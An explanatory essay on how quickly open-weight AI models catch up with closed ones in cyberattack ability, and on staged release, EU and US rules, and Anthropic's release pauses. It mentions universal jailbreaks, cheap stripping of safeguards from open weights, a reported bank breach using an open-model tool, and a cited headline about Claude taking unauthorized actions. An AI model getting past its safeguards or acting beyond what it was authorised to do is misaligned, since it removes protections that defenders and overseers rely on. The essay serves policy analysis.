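The value of withholding a model's weights depends on how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute measured this for cyberattacks by giving both kinds of model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and longer exercises in simulated networks. One exercise was a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

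| Open model | Type of test | Closed model with similar results | Gap in release dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The Institute summarises this as a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait, a senior official at the Institute, had similarly estimated 5 to 7 months in June. The figure for long attacks is less certain than the one for short tasks because it comes from fewer tests, and the simulated networks had no defenders. The results cover only cybersecurity, so the gap in biology could be quite different. The Institute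 also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

The gap was also measured on past models and may not hold for newer ones. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability the Institute had ever seen, and it warned that open models might not match them on the same schedule. The evidence since then is mixed. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building browser exploits about four months later, but a joint British and American test found that another new open model, Kimi K3, still trailed the leading American closed models.

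The Institute treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare. While only closed models have a dangerous new ability, defenders can use those models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same ability without safeguards. The length of that time depends on how well the closed model is protected. If someone finds a universal jailbreak one month after release, defenders get one month instead of four to seven. A safeguard that adds only hours to an expert's work can still be valuable if the company patches each jailbreak quickly enough to keep most attackers out for the whole period.

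A few months may be too short for some organizations to prepare. A software company can often fix a known flaw in days, but a hospital or water company may run old equipment that takes years to replace. The preparation time helps hospitals and water companies only if they use it for protections they can add quickly.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can give defenders more time to prepare by releasing a model to them first. OpenAI applied this idea in 2019, when it published its language model GPT-2 in four successively larger versions over nine months while watching for misuse.

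Staged release now usually means choosing who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have released models to selected partners first. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited group in April 2026. The Next Web reports that it released Claude Fable 5, the version with added classifiers, to the public on 9 June. Selected defenders therefore had about four months with this level of ability before anyone could download a model close to it, GLM-5.3, in August. For the first two of those months, the public had no access to such a model.

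Developers of open models can also release a model in stages, offering it through an API before publishing its weights. During that period they can watch how people misuse it and can still withdraw it. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 only weeks before publishing its weights. A delay that short leaves time for outside testing, but too little for much of the world to prepare. Publishing the weights also removes the protection of the earlier stages, so a staged release only postpones the decision about whether the weights are safe to publish.

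### What the law requires

In 2024 the American government's position was to monitor open-weight models without restricting them. That July the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published a report that President Biden had requested. The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in future. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare the risks of open-weight models with those of closed models and other existing technology, and be ready to act. That position was defensible when the best open models were much weaker than today's. The report did not specify how capable models would have to be before the government should step in.

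Under the European Union's binding AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then test the model (including against attacks), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act exempts open models from some paperwork, but not from these duties. If the weights will be open, the developer has to do most of this work before publishing them.

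The threshold is a crude measure of danger. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the processor's full rated speed, the 2.1 million processor-hours spent on gpt-oss-120b come to

2,100,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴

which is under the limit, and real training runs more slowly than the rated speed. By this estimate, which leaves out any computing used to prepare the training data, one of the most carefully tested open models wouldn't automatically have counted as a systemic risk. A model like Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion of its weights for each token, would cross the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, a normal amount for a large model.

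The rules also barely cover people who remove safeguards. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Fine-tuning Kimi K3 on 100 examples of 500 tokens would use about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly a hundred million times less than a third of the threshold. The duties therefore stay with the original developer, who can no longer control the copies.

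In the United States, the voluntary federal plan for pre-release checks exempts open models. This seems backwards for safety, because an open developer, unlike a closed provider, can't correct a mistake after release. The government does test some open models once they are out, and its standards institute, NIST, rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for cyberattacks so far. Testing at that stage can warn defenders but can't change the release. Mandatory pre-release checks would also have limited reach, because the leading open models come from China, where an American agency has no power to delay them.

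### The House report on Chinese models

Congress has focused on who makes open models. A bill that advanced in September 2026 would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, with Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples.

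The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a report with the House's select committee on China, compares Chinese models to the Chinese telecoms equipment that American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. An AI model could be harder to remove, because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from. The committees' chairs want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

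The report is mostly about dependence on China, but it also discusses misuse. It says a few thousand dollars of computing can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3. It also cites public reports that an attacker breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If those reports are right, open models already help with serious crimes. The reports don't establish how much the model contributed or whether the attacker had to remove any safeguards.

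The proposed restrictions would do little to prevent that kind of attack, because they would control which models American contractors and infrastructure companies use, while a criminal abroad could still download the same weights. The plan to build American alternatives could add to the problem if it produced a more capable open model than any that exists now. American developers would need to test such a model the way OpenAI tested gpt-oss, against an absolute limit as well as against its Chinese rivals.

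The supply of open Chinese models may not last either. The House report says that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If China stopped releasing open models, the gap between open and closed models would probably widen again, and any new American open release would add more risk relative to what was already available.

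### A closed model can also be too cheap to attack

The decision to release a closed model also depends on the resources an attack requires. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that block misuse. He said these filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

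FAR.AI's tests in July had found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, so Anthropic's filters were already among the hardest to beat. The pause makes sense if filters have to become harder to beat as models become more capable. A filter that takes an expert days to get past may be adequate for a model that gives modest help with a cyberattack, but not for one that can carry out the whole attack.

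Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment. Together, the two delays address the main threats to a closed model, which are jailbreaks and theft of the weights.

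A developer that publishes weights gains less from the same kind of delay, because better filters don't protect published weights. The delay is useful only if the developer uses it for testing, defenders use it to prepare, or researchers find safeguards that survive tampering.

Amodei wants governments to be able to enforce such delays by blocking the release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the power but expects disputed judgement calls, because the science of assessing these risks is still poor. The gpt-oss review had the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since OpenAI's reviewers never learned what result would have stopped the release. A regulator would have to publish that threshold in advance and, for an open-weight model,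 apply it before the first download.
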